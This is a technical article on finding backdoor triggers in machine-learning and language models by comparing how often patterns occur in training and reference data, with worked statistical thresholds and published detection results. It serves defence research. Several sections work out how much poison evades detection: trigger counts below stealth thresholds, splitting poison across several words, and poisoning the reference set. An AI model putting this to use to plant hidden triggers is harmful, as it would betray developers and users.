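# Finding backdoor triggers by comparing how often patterns occur in training and test data

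## What support rates are and what comparing them can show

A backdoor is a behaviour an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its developers expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, which means altering or adding examples so that they contain the trigger and are paired with the answer it should later produce. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) attribute the effect to the model learning a strong correlation between the trigger and a class the attacker chose.

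In this kind of poisoning, every poisoned example contains the trigger, so the trigger occurs more often in the training data than it would have without the attack. If the defender also has data that the attacker did not touch, comparing the trigger's frequency in the two datasets may reveal the excess.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They planted a small red square in a random 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed the labels of those images to class 0. Adding a red square to a photograph of a horse or a ship can then make a model trained on these images put it in class 0. In language models, the trigger is normally text. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately poisoned language models, defines a trigger as a phrase of one or more tokens, which are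 the words and word fragments that such models read.

The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, here 1%, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Published definitions differ slightly. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) divides the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones. This makes little difference at 1%, but if one-fifth of the dataset is poisoned, it gives a rate of 25%. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) at one point describes the rate as the percentage of samples that contain the trigger, which matches the definition above only if no clean example contains the trigger by accident.

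Researchers measure whether a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Wang and colleagues compute the same fraction on clean inputs and call it the false trigger rate. Both rates describe the trained model. The poisoning rate, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, describes the data and does not determine either of them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on models that summarize code, a poisoning rate of 0.01% had no effect with 10,000 training examples, only one of which was poisoned. With 200,000 examples, 20 of them poisoned, the same rate produced working backdoors in two of the models, CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

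### Support, support rate and support gap

To compare how often patterns occur, a defender needs a training set, reference data, and a list of patterns that a program can recognise. The defender does not need the trained model. Each pattern has a pattern test, a function φ that returns 1 if the pattern is in an example's input x and 0 otherwise. The test can be as simple as a search for the word "return" or as complex as a second model that detects red squares.

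Khaddaj and colleagues call such a function a feature. They define its support in a training set S, whose examples each consist of an input x and a label y, as

Φ(S) = {(x, y) ∈ S : φ(x) = 1}

Support in this sense is a set of examples, not a number or a rate, though the same paper elsewhere also uses "support" for the number of examples. A defender who has this set can read the suspicious examples or delete them. A trigger's support always includes every poisoned example and may include innocent ones.

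The size of the set, |Φ(S)|, is the support count. Divided by the size of the dataset, it gives the support rate:

r(S) = |Φ(S)| / |S|

For a training set T and reference data R, the support gap is r(T) − r(R) and the support ratio is r(T) / r(R). The red square has a support rate of 1% in the poisoned training set. If no clean photograph contains one, its gap is one percentage point and its ratio is infinite.

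Many patterns also occur naturally. Suppose a fraction c of clean examples contain the pattern, and the attacker inserts it into a fraction ε of the training set without regard to which examples already have it. All the poisoned examples contain the pattern, and so does a fraction c of the rest, so the training rate is ε + (1 − ε)c. The rate in clean reference data is c, so the gap is ε(1 − c). The table shows this for a poisoning rate of 1%. The two named rows use the natural rates that Wang and colleagues report for two tokens in Java code; the other figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

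| Natural rate of the pattern | Training rate after 1% poisoning | Support gap (percentage points) | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 1.00 | 11 |
| 1% ("println") | 1.99% | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 77.35% ("return") | 77.58% | 0.23 | 1.003 |

The gap cannot exceed the poisoning rate unless chance or some other difference between the datasets adds to it. The gap shrinks as the pattern becomes more common in clean data, and the ratio drops sharply much sooner.

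The comparison also works only if the list contains the right pattern. For one set of models in *ToxScreen*, clean prompts contain the phrase "the year is 2026" and poisoned prompts contain "the year is 2027". A test for "the year is" returns 1 on both, so the test must include the number to separate them.

"Support rate" is not a standard term in research on backdoors, and no established detection method goes by that name, but the quantity appears under other names. Wang and colleagues use "token frequency" for the percentage of samples that contain a given token. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate "pattern prevalence", the frequency of a way of writing code in large public collections. Both measure a rate in a single body of data, and neither subtracts one rate from another. Ye and colleagues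 look for low-prevalence patterns because these make effective triggers, while Wang and colleagues recommend that defenders screen rare tokens first.

### Support in data mining

The term "support" comes from research on shopping baskets. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, looked for regularities in sales records. One example is the rule that 90% of the transactions that include bread and butter also include milk, where 90% is the rule's confidence. The rule's support is the fraction of all transactions that contain all three items. Their "support" is therefore a rate, and they use "support count" for the number of transactions.

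*Efficient Mining of Emerging Patterns* (Dong and Li, 1999) defines an emerging pattern as a set of items whose support increases significantly from one dataset to another. Dong and Li intended the definition for trends over time and contrasts between classes of data, but it applies to any two datasets. If the first dataset is reference data and the second is training data, a trigger is an emerging pattern. In the same year, Stephen Bay and Michael Pazzani presented STUCCO, a program that searches for contrast sets, which are combinations of attributes whose frequencies differ substantially between groups.

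Kralj Novak, Lavrač and Webb (2009) showed in *Supervised Descriptive Rule Discovery* that searching for emerging patterns and searching for contrast sets between two groups are the same task described in different terms, although the two use different scores. Researchers working on contrast sets subtract one support from the other and keep the patterns whose difference reaches a chosen threshold. Those working on emerging patterns divide one support by the other and call the result the growth rate. In the paper's example, one pattern has supports of 10% and 1%, and another has supports of 70% and 10%. The first has the higher growth rate (10 against 7) but a much smaller difference (9 percentage points against 60).

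The ratio can help find triggers, since a poisoned pattern is likely to have a small gap and a large ratio, but a screen that uses it also needs a minimum count or gap. The ratio is infinite for every pattern missing from the reference data, including a misspelling that occurs once in the training set. Wang and colleagues note that tokens with only a few occurrences dominate the frequency list of their code dataset, so a screen on the ratio alone would flag many rare but harmless patterns.

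Data mining also had to deal with the large number of possible combinations. If bread, butter and milk often occur together, then bread and butter must occur together at least as often, so a search for frequent combinations can skip any that contain a rare one. Dong and Li point out that this shortcut fails for emerging patterns, because a combination can become more frequent even when none of its parts noticeably does. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tests, among other choices, backdoor triggers made of several frequent words that never all occur together in the data the attacker expects. If three such words each occur in 20% of clean examples, poisoning at 1% raises each word's rate to 20.8%, which a defender could easily attribute to a difference in topic, while the combination's rate rises from 0% to 1%. To see that rise, the defender has to count triples, and a vocabulary of 10,000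 words contains about 167 billion of them. Testing more patterns also produces more differences by chance, which affects where to set a threshold.

### Counting patterns together with labels

A support gap ignores the labels, although the attacker wants the model to learn the link between trigger and label. It measures a difference in the probability of a pattern given the group, where the groups are the two datasets. Bay and Pazzani (2000), in *Discovering and Describing Category Differences*, distinguish this from the probability of the group given the pattern, which is needed for prediction. Their example uses data on students admitted to the University of California, Irvine. Native speakers of English made up 39.8% of those who enrolled and 47.9% of those who went elsewhere, but knowing that a student is a native speaker is little help in predicting whether that student will enrol. An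 example of the second kind of probability is that 98% of admitted students with a grade average above 4 who lived more than 100 miles away turned the offer down.

A label-conditioned count applies this second kind of probability to the labels of the training set. In the CIFAR-10 example, all 500 images with a red square have label 0, while only about a tenth of the other images do. The method is convenient because the defender can see this without any reference data. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) scores how strongly each word in a set of film-review sentences is associated with a label, and under two of the three attacks shown, the outliers are the triggers. This result supports counting words with labels, but it doesn't directly test the comparison of training and reference data, which can in principle detect a planted pattern even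 when its labels look normal.

### What to compare the training data with

The comparison assumes that, without poisoning, the pattern would be about equally frequent in both datasets. Cinà and colleagues describe a similar assumption behind machine learning in general, that training data represent the data a model will be used on. How well the equal-frequency assumption holds for a support gap depends on where the reference data come from.

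A trusted clean set consists of data that the attacker could not alter, for instance because the defender wrote or checked it. A gap measured against such a set comes closest to the formula above. However, the set may be too small to give reliable rates for rare patterns. In 1,000 examples, a pattern with a rate of 0.1% should occur once, but could easily occur twice or not at all. A set that the defender wrote in-house also differs from the training data in style and subject, which produces gaps unrelated to any backdoor.

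Using a held-out test split takes no extra work, since developers set one aside anyway, but it may contain the same poison. Suppose an attacker plants a pattern in 600 of 60,000 images on the web, and a developer collects all of them and splits them at random into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. About 500 poisoned images land in the training set and 100 in the test set. The support rate is about 1% in both sets, so the gap is close to zero, as it would be at any poisoning rate. The split exposes poisoning only if the attacker changed the training portion alone, as happens when someone tampers with a finished dataset and redistributes it. Wang and colleagues consider both routes and regard tampering with public code before anyone collects it as more practical. In their experiments, they poison the training set and draw test examples from elsewhere, so their test data are cleaner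 than a developer's random split might be.

If the data is split by source instead of at random, so that all the files from one code repository go to the same side, a repository full of poisoned files produces a gap between the training and test support rates. A harmless repository whose author has an odd habit can produce the same gap. In the Java part of CodeSearchNet, the public dataset that Wang and colleagues used, half of the repositories contribute at least 20 functions, enough for one programmer's habits to look like a small poisoning campaign.

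Live inputs, such as the prompts customers send to a deployed model, are the only reference data in which a defender might catch the attacker using the trigger. Until the attack begins, the trigger is absent or rare there, so the gap between its rates in training data and live inputs is about as wide as it would be against a clean set. The gap narrows once the attacker starts using the trigger. A pattern that was over-represented in training and suddenly becomes frequent in live inputs would deserve attention for both reasons. Live inputs also differ from training data for innocent reasons more than other reference data do, because customers' prompts cover different topics and use different wording from the web pages or textbooks the model trained on.

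The attacker may also use a form of the trigger that does not appear in the poisoned examples. *Lilith* (2026) studies attacks that use a single trigger in training and a range of variants at the time of use, none identical to the original. In one *ToxScreen* setting, the poisoned prompts contain phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the phrase that later triggers the behaviour is "Joe Biden", which never occurs in the training data. In such cases, counting any one exact phrase does not reveal the link between the training and test data.

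### Four possible outcomes

For each pattern, the defender has two rates, each of which may be high or low. High and low are relative, so a trigger that appears in only 1% of examples has a high rate if the reference rate is 0.01%.

Poisoning should make a pattern common in the training data and rare in the reference data, so this difference is the main thing to look for. A change of source or period also produces it, as do duplicate documents and a licence notice that one large contributor pastes into every file. The defender can often identify the cause by reading the examples in the support, which is a good reason to keep the set as well as the count.

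A pattern that is common in both the training and test data is most likely an ordinary feature of the data. Attackers may also have reason to avoid such patterns. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) plants backdoors in models of DNA sequences. Two of its triggers worked, but one built on the TATA box, a common genetic motif, did not work at any stage of training. The model read DNA in six-letter pieces, and the last piece of the TATA trigger was the third most frequent in the training set. The paper compares this to choosing "the" as a trigger in English. Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they tried 96 tokens with natural rates between 0.1% and 1%. Rarer tokens tended to give higher attack success, but the correlations were modest (−0.22, −0.11 and −0.40 for three models, the second not statistically significant).

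By contrast, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* found that when one model learns from another's outputs, a backdoor is more likely to survive the transfer if its trigger uses more frequent tokens. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more broadly that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. A pattern may also be common in both datasets because both are poisoned, so the defender can treat such a pattern as harmless only to the extent that they trust the reference data.

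Most patterns are rare in both the training and test data. They are names, typing errors and unusual turns of phrase, and a defender can do little with them individually. But a trigger can be one of them. Wang and colleagues put 20 poisoned examples into a training set of 300,000, a support rate of less than 0.007%, and a fixed line of code still worked as a trigger more than 70% of the time on CodeT5 and more than 60% on CodeT5+. When they used the full dataset of 454,451 examples with the same 20 poisoned ones, the trigger's success rates fell to between 2% and 3%.

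In the remaining case, a pattern is rare in training and common in the reference data, so the gap is negative. Usually this means that the reference data are newer or cover other subjects, or that the developer filtered something out of the training set. With live inputs, it may also mean that an attacker is using a variant that the training data lack. A poisoning attack can also cause a small negative gap. Ye and colleagues plant triggers by replacing a common way of writing code with a rare equivalent, such as a "for" loop with a "while" loop, which raises the count of the rare construction and can lower the count of the common one.

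Counts alone cannot establish that a pattern triggers a behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the same problem with a method that examines the model and ranks vocabulary words by how much further training changed the way the model reads them. In three of the paper's settings, the trigger ranked high in the backdoored model, but it also ranked high in a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included. A high rank therefore showed that the model had learned to read the trigger, not that the trigger controlled its behaviour. The paper advises auditors to add a candidate trigger to clean prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with those of the model it was trained from. This advice also applies to a pattern with a large support gap.

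## Setting thresholds: a worked example

The support gap of a harmless pattern is rarely zero, because chance puts a few more copies in one dataset than in the other. A defender therefore needs a threshold, and its height depends on the amount of data, the number of patterns tested, and how much the two datasets differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

In this invented example, a developer has 50,000 product reviews for training and 10,000 clean reviews for reference, the same sizes as CIFAR-10's training and test sets. The developer tests 100,000 patterns, each a word or short phrase. One is "kindly", which appears in 0.2% of clean reviews. The counts in this example are expected values, and real counts would vary around them.

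### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

Suppose an attacker puts "kindly" into 500 of the training reviews, a poisoning rate of 1%. The share of training reviews containing the word rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 1.198%, or 599 reviews, while 20 reviews in the reference set contain it. The support gap is 0.998 percentage points.

The two-proportion z-test divides this gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the word were equally common in both sources:

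z = (r(T) − r(R)) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) )

Here n and m are the sizes of the training and reference sets, and p is the word's rate in the two sets combined (619 in 60,000, or 1.03%). The standard error is 0.11 percentage points, so z is 9.0.

If the attacker poisons only 50 reviews, the expected counts are 150 and 20, the gap is 0.1 percentage points and z is 1.7. A z at least that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This probability, called the p-value, covers only gaps in one direction because poisoning should make the trigger more common in training. Researchers also compute z-scores for label-conditioned counts.

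### Correcting for 100,000 patterns

The customary limit for a p-value is 5%, so many researchers would accept 4% as significant in a single test. With 100,000 harmless patterns, a 5% limit produces about 5,000 false alarms. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in searches for small structures that are more common in one collection of graphs than in another. Such searches often test billions of patterns, so at least one false alarm is almost certain.

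The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. For 100,000 patterns, the limit becomes 0.05/100,000, or 5 in 10 million, which corresponds to a z of about 4.9. The z for "kindly" is well above this with 500 poisoned copies but far below it with 50.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. A false discovery rate of 5% means that, on average, up to one in 20 flagged patterns may be harmless. That may suit a defender who plans to read the flagged examples anyway. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/100,000, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then flags every pattern up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its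 limit.

If only one pattern has a very small p-value, this procedure gives the same limit as Bonferroni. If 100 patterns do, the limit for the hundredth is 100 times looser, or a z of about 3.9. A long fixed trigger phrase might help the defender by loosening the limit, because every word and word pair in the phrase becomes more common at once. A harmless change of topic also loosens the limit, though, and lets more false alarms through. Neither is likely to loosen it enough to catch 50 copies of "kindly". For the procedure to flag a p-value of 4.3%, about 86,000 of the 100,000 patterns would need p-values at least that small.

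### The smallest attack the test can find

The z-test uses a bell curve to approximate the effect of chance. The approximation is poor when one count is close to zero, as it will be if the attacker invents a word. Fisher's exact test, which Sugiyama and colleagues use, avoids the approximation. It takes the total number of occurrences as given and asks how likely they would be to fall this unevenly if they were scattered at random over both datasets. The probability of exactly x occurrences in training and x′ in the reference data is

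q(x) = C(n, x) · C(m, x′) / C(n + m, x + x′)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x examples from n. The p-value is the sum of this probability over the observed split and every split with more of the occurrences in training.

If a made-up word such as "quorvle" never occurs naturally, all k copies are in the training set and no split could be more uneven. The p-value is then simply the chance that every copy lands in training, which is very close to

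(n / (n + m))^k

In the example this is (5/6)^k, which drops below 5 in 10 million at k = 80. The stealth threshold for an invented word is therefore 79 copies, or 0.158% of the training set. The z-test would miss anything below 120 copies, so the exact test is the better choice here.

Solving for k gives the number of copies at which the test flags such a word:

k ≥ ln(number of patterns / 0.05) / ln(1 + m/n)

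The number of copies needed for a flag depends much more on the size of the reference set than on the length of the list. With as many reference reviews as training reviews, 21 copies are enough, and with ten times as many, 7 are. Lengthening the list from 100,000 patterns to all 167 billion three-word combinations of a 10,000-word vocabulary only raises the requirement from 80 copies to about 160. The main obstacle to testing combinations is therefore the computation needed to count them.

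Even a threshold of 21 copies may be too high to catch some backdoors. Wang and colleagues planted working backdoors in code models with 20 poisoned examples, one fewer than the minimum the test can detect with equally large datasets and 100,000 patterns.

Sugiyama and colleagues recover some sensitivity with an idea from Robert Tarone. A pattern with very few occurrences cannot reach significance, however those occurrences are split between the training and test data. It therefore cannot cause a false alarm, and the correction can leave it out. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 patterns are common enough to reach significance, an invented word needs 67 copies instead of 80. An invented word with 50 copies is too rare and is left out.

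Poison is harder to find when the trigger also occurs naturally. For "kindly", the expected z reaches 4.9 at about 190 poisoned copies (the exact test needs about 170). An attack of that size would go undetected roughly half the time, because the natural counts vary by chance.

An attacker can also spread the poison over several triggers. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes a defence based on word counts and notes that using several trigger words lowers each word's rate, so the defender may need a lower threshold. If the 500 poisoned reviews use ten different words, each as rare as "kindly" and each appearing in 50 of those reviews, every word has a z of 1.7 and the test flags none of them. A pattern test that returns 1 when a review contains any of the ten words would find the excess, with a z of 5.4 if no clean review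 contains two of them, but it is difficult to know which words to group.

### Harmless differences between the datasets

These calculations assume that clean reviews in the two datasets come from the same source. Suppose the reference reviews are from a different year, and "streaming" occurs in 2% of the training reviews but only 1.5% of the reference reviews. Its z is 3.3, too low for the test to flag it. But z grows with the square root of the amount of data. If both datasets were slightly more than twice as large, the test would flag "streaming", and with ten times the data z would be 10.5. In a corpus of millions of documents, the test would flag harmless patterns because of tiny differences in topic or period.

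Kilgarriff (2005) argues in *Language is never, ever, ever, random* that, with enough text, a test of whether two samples differ will almost always find a difference. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves and compared the word counts. If the words themselves had been scattered at random, the measure of discrepancy would have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and was still 1.15 for the group of rarest words.

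The two halves had the same source and period. The discrepancies arose because an author who uses a word once is likely to use it again in the same text. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, explains that this clustering causes false positives and recommends treating a corpus as a sample of documents, not of individual words. A support count partly does this, since it counts each example only once however often the pattern appears in it. If many examples come from the same author or code repository, the problem returns, and the defender can count authors or repositories instead.

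Counting each contributor once makes some attacks harder to find. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a way to detect poisoned images, considers an attack by a single malicious contributor. In this example, 500 poisoned reviews from one account would count as one occurrence. The test would flag "quorvle" only if the word came from at least 80 different accounts, assuming the numbers of accounts in the two datasets are also in a ratio of five to one.

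Counting by contributor does not help with a real change in how often people use a word. To allow for such a change, the defender can set a shift tolerance τ and test whether the gap is larger than τ. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) develop a test of this kind for whole datasets. They stress that a dataset that passes is within tolerance but not necessarily identical to the reference. With a tolerance of zero, the test becomes an ordinary test for any difference.

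For a single pattern, the corresponding z-score is

z = (r(T) − r(R) − τ) / SE

The standard error SE must now describe chance variation when the true gap is exactly τ. The defender finds the rates r₁ and r₂ that best fit the counts while being τ apart, then calculates SE = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n + r₂(1 − r₂)/m ). Zhou and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of shuffling examples between the two datasets and seeing how large a gap results. Shuffling simulates datasets that don't differ, so it gives the wrong threshold when the test allows for some difference.

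With a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, "streaming" has a z of zero no matter how much data the developer collects. "Kindly" with 500 poisoned copies has a z of 5.7, which is still high enough to flag.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should reflect how much clean data vary. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two known datasets and using it as the limit for an unknown pair. For support rates, a defender could take two trusted batches that differ in date or source about as much as the training and reference data do, calculate the gap in each pattern's rate between them, and set the tolerance above nearly all those gaps. If the list of patterns is long, many harmless ones can still exceed the tolerance. For example, a tolerance that covers 99.9% of 100,000 harmless patterns leaves 100 above it.

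In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of PubMed abstracts that contained each word in each year, which is a support rate, and compared it with the rate they expected from earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected rate by more than 1 percentage point. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the largest excess was 6 points. In 2024, "potential" was 5.2 points above its expected rate, which the researchers attribute to the use of language models for writing. The expected rates already allow for growth, so the difference between a word's actual rates in two years can be larger than these figures.

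A defender who set a tolerance of 1 point during the quiet years would have faced many false alarms in 2020 and again in 2024. A tolerance of 6 points would have prevented most of them, but in the review example it would let through an invented word that appears in 3,000 of the 50,000 training reviews. Even the 1-point tolerance would miss "kindly" with 500 copies, because its gap is only 0.998 points.

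Rare words usually change less in absolute terms, so it makes sense to give them a smaller tolerance. This fails when a new word spreads for harmless reasons, as "covid" did in 2020. Using the ratio of the two rates has the same problem, since "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as Kobak and colleagues expected. Groups of words need their own tolerance. In 2024, the share of abstracts containing at least one of ten common style words was 13.4 points above expectation, far more than for any one word. A defender who groups possible triggers to find poison split among them will therefore also pick up more harmless drift.

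Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a similar screen on data for training language models. Their screen flags an example according to how much more often its words occur in the suspect dataset than in a reference dataset. They used Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, as the reference. They set the threshold so that the screen flagged 5% of another clean collection, Dolly, which allows for differences between sources. The screen wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset the researchers had made themselves, so the threshold worked reasonably well on that dataset too. On a dataset poisoned with the fixed trigger word "BadMagick", the screen caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

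The screen failed against Draganov and colleagues' own attack, in which a model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, writes ordinary short answers and filters then remove any visible reference to the preference. The screen flagged only 4.1% to 5.1% of these examples, about the same share as it would flag in clean data. When they used a clean version of the dataset as the reference, the range was 4.3% to 5.4%. A better reference and threshold made almost no difference, presumably because the poison did not depend on any particular word.

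### What the tolerance lets through

A gap smaller than the tolerance goes undetected, even with unlimited data. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, an attacker can always hide an invented word in 250 of the 50,000 training reviews. With only 10,000 reference reviews, the attacker can hide it in more, because the test must also allow for chance differences.

The table shows how many poisoned copies give an expected z of 4.9, with their share of the training set in brackets. All values come from the z-test and are rounded to two significant figures. For an invented word without a tolerance, the exact test lowers the number of copies from 120 to 80.

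| Natural rate of the pattern | Copies needed, no tolerance | Copies needed, tolerance of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 (0.24%) | 370 (0.74%) |
| 0.2% | 190 (0.39%) | 450 (0.91%) |
| 1% | 330 (0.67%) | 590 (1.2%) |
| 20% | 1,400 (2.8%) | 1,700 (3.4%) |

The tolerance matters most for rare patterns, where it triples the number of copies an attacker can use. For a word that already appears in a fifth of all reviews, natural variation hides far more poison than the tolerance does.

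Attacks in this range can work. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 150 CIFAR-10 images (0.3%) with a simple patch, and the backdoor succeeded on every triggered test image. If the patch never occurs in clean images and the defender has a pattern test for it, the exact test with 10,000 reference images would flag those 150 copies, but not with a tolerance of 0.5 points.

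### Poison in the reference data

If the attacker has also poisoned the reference data, the gap shrinks. Let ε_T and ε_R be the poisoning rates in the training and reference data, and c the pattern's natural rate. The expected gap is

(ε_T + (1 − ε_T)c) − (ε_R + (1 − ε_R)c) = (ε_T − ε_R)(1 − c)

If the training and reference data come from a random split of one poisoned collection, ε_T and ε_R are equal on average, so the expected gap is zero. More data or a better test cannot change this. If the reference data are half as poisoned as the training data, the gap is half what it would be against clean data.

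For "kindly" with 500 poisoned training reviews, 50 poisoned reviews in the reference set reduce z from 9.0 to 4.3. Even 44, or 0.44% of the reference set, are enough to bring z below the threshold. For an invented word, a single copy in the reference data raises the number of training copies needed to reach the threshold from 80 to about 95.

Some other defences are more fragile. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that learns from a clean reference set and looks for unusual fine and coarse detail in images. With 100 clean reference images, it caught 99.95% of poisoned examples. When one of the 100 was poisoned, it caught 3.11%.

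Other detectors work better when the trusted data also contain the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that analyses the model instead of counting patterns, on a model whose training data were 5% poisoned. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned input as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three versions of the detector scored between 0.96 and 0.99 with the same trigger in 1% of the trusted data, and between 0.88 and 0.93 with it in 5%. At 5%, the trusted data were as poisoned as the training data, so the expected support gap would have been zero.

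*SCR* assumes that a small set of clean, labelled examples is available, and describes this assumption as common in earlier work on defences. Zeng and colleagues found that neither human inspectors nor existing automated methods could reliably pick out clean examples from data that may be poisoned. Their method, META-SIFT, selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. They note that a clean set less than 1% the size of the training data can be enough for effective defences.

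A reference set 1% the size of the training set is too small for comparing support rates. In the review example, it would contain 500 reviews, and the exact test would flag an invented word only once it appeared in about 1,440 training reviews, or 2.9% of the training set. A subset that an algorithm selected because it looks clean may also differ from a random sample in ways that distort the natural rates.

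### Other meanings of stealth

A stealth threshold of 79 copies applies only to detection by comparing counts. Researchers have no agreed measure of how stealthy a backdoor is. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on image models using measures of three things: how much the trigger changes the image, how clearly the model's internal representations separate triggered images from clean ones, and how far the backdoor is concentrated in particular parts of the model. None of these measures is a count of how often a trigger occurs.

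The measures often disagreed, although different measures of image change tended to rank the attacks similarly within a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.69. The correlation between image change and concentration in the model was −0.28, so attacks that altered images less tended to leave somewhat clearer traces inside the model. A different attack left the smallest trace in each of the three categories.

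Tajalli and colleagues also recommend reporting attack success alongside any claim of stealth, because a failed backdoor leaves little to find. The same advice applies to counts of a trigger's copies, since the number an attacker needs varies with the data and the attack. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, an attack called Adap-Patch succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images from CIFAR-10 but only 3.0% of those from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

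## Text: counting words and sentence structures

Text classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, so it is possible to count how often a pattern occurs with each label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (Xuanli He and colleagues, 2023) introduces Z-defence, a screen based on these counts. It needs only the training data and runs before training.

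### The z-score of a feature

Z-defence looks at features, which are words or other simple patterns. For each one, it compares a label's share among the examples that contain the feature with the label's share in the whole training set:

z = (p̂ − p) / √( p(1 − p)/n )

Here n is the number of training examples that contain the feature, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p is the share of all training examples that have the label. The denominator is the standard error of p̂ for a feature unrelated to the label. Suppose a word occurs in 100 reviews, all of them negative, and half of all reviews are negative. Then p̂ is 1, p is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.05, so z = (1 − 0.5)/0.05 = 10.

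When every example with the feature has the same label, the formula simplifies to √(n(1 − p)/p). The score grows with the square root of the count and falls as the label becomes more common. A hundred such examples give a z of 30 if the label covers a tenth of the dataset, but only 3.3 if it covers nine-tenths. A trigger is therefore harder to find this way when the attacker's target is already the most common label.

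A low cut-off would flag much of the ordinary vocabulary. The formula treats a clean feature as unrelated to the label, but a word like "dull" appears mostly in negative reviews. If 1,000 reviews contain it and 91% of them are negative, its z is 26. He and colleagues therefore calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the z-scores and flag features whose scores lie about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean. If the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, for example, the cut-off would be a z of 54, not 18.

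They chose 18 after seeing where the extreme scores fell in preliminary experiments. When they varied it, lower cut-offs discarded more clean examples and higher ones missed more poison, though neither changed much beyond 18. Such a high cut-off also limits how many features the screen can flag. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one value in 324 can lie 18 or more standard deviations from the mean, whatever the distribution, so a vocabulary of 10,000 words can have at most 30 flagged. An attack that gave hundreds of words extreme scores would raise the standard deviation and so hide some of them.

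### Words and parse trees

Z-defence uses two kinds of feature. The first is a single word or a pair of neighbouring words. The second is a path down a sentence's parse tree, from the top to one word's part of speech. A parse tree is a diagram that divides the sentence into phrases, and those into smaller phrases, until each word has a part of speech. For instance, the path ROOT → NP → ADJP → RB passes through a noun phrase and an adjective phrase to an adverb. Two sentences can share this path without sharing any words, so the pattern is purely structural.

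He and colleagues tested both kinds against three attacks. The first inserts rare, meaningless strings such as "cf" into a sentence. The second inserts a fixed sentence, which for film reviews was "I watched this movie". The third, the syntactic attack, has no fixed wording. A paraphrasing program rewrites each poisoned sentence to fit a template, which here was a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, a review calling a film "a charming and often affecting journey" became "when he's charming, he's charming".

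*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) explains that the designers of the syntactic attack parsed the original training sentences and chose the rarest of the 20 most common structures as their template. A model seldom sees this structure in clean text, so it can more easily learn to link it with the attacker's label. The template's rarity also produces a wide support gap. If 1% of clean sentences fit the template, poisoning 20% of the training set raises the template's share of training sentences to 20.8%.

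### Results with a fifth of the data poisoned

The experiments used four datasets: 67,349 extracts from film reviews (SST-2), 11,916 posts marked as offensive or not (OLID), 108,000 news items on four topics (AG News), and 100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may answer it (QNLI). The researchers poisoned 20% of the training examples in each dataset. The table gives error rates for two of the datasets, as percentages of the poisoned or clean examples.

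| Dataset and attack | Poison missed by word counts | Clean data lost to word counts | Poison missed by tree paths | Clean data lost to tree paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 16.7 |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.5 | 23.6 |
| SST-2, syntactic | 1.2 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 25.0 |
| AG News, rare words | 0.0 | 3.6 | 62.9 | 37.6 |
| AG News, fixed sentence | 0.0 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 16.6 |
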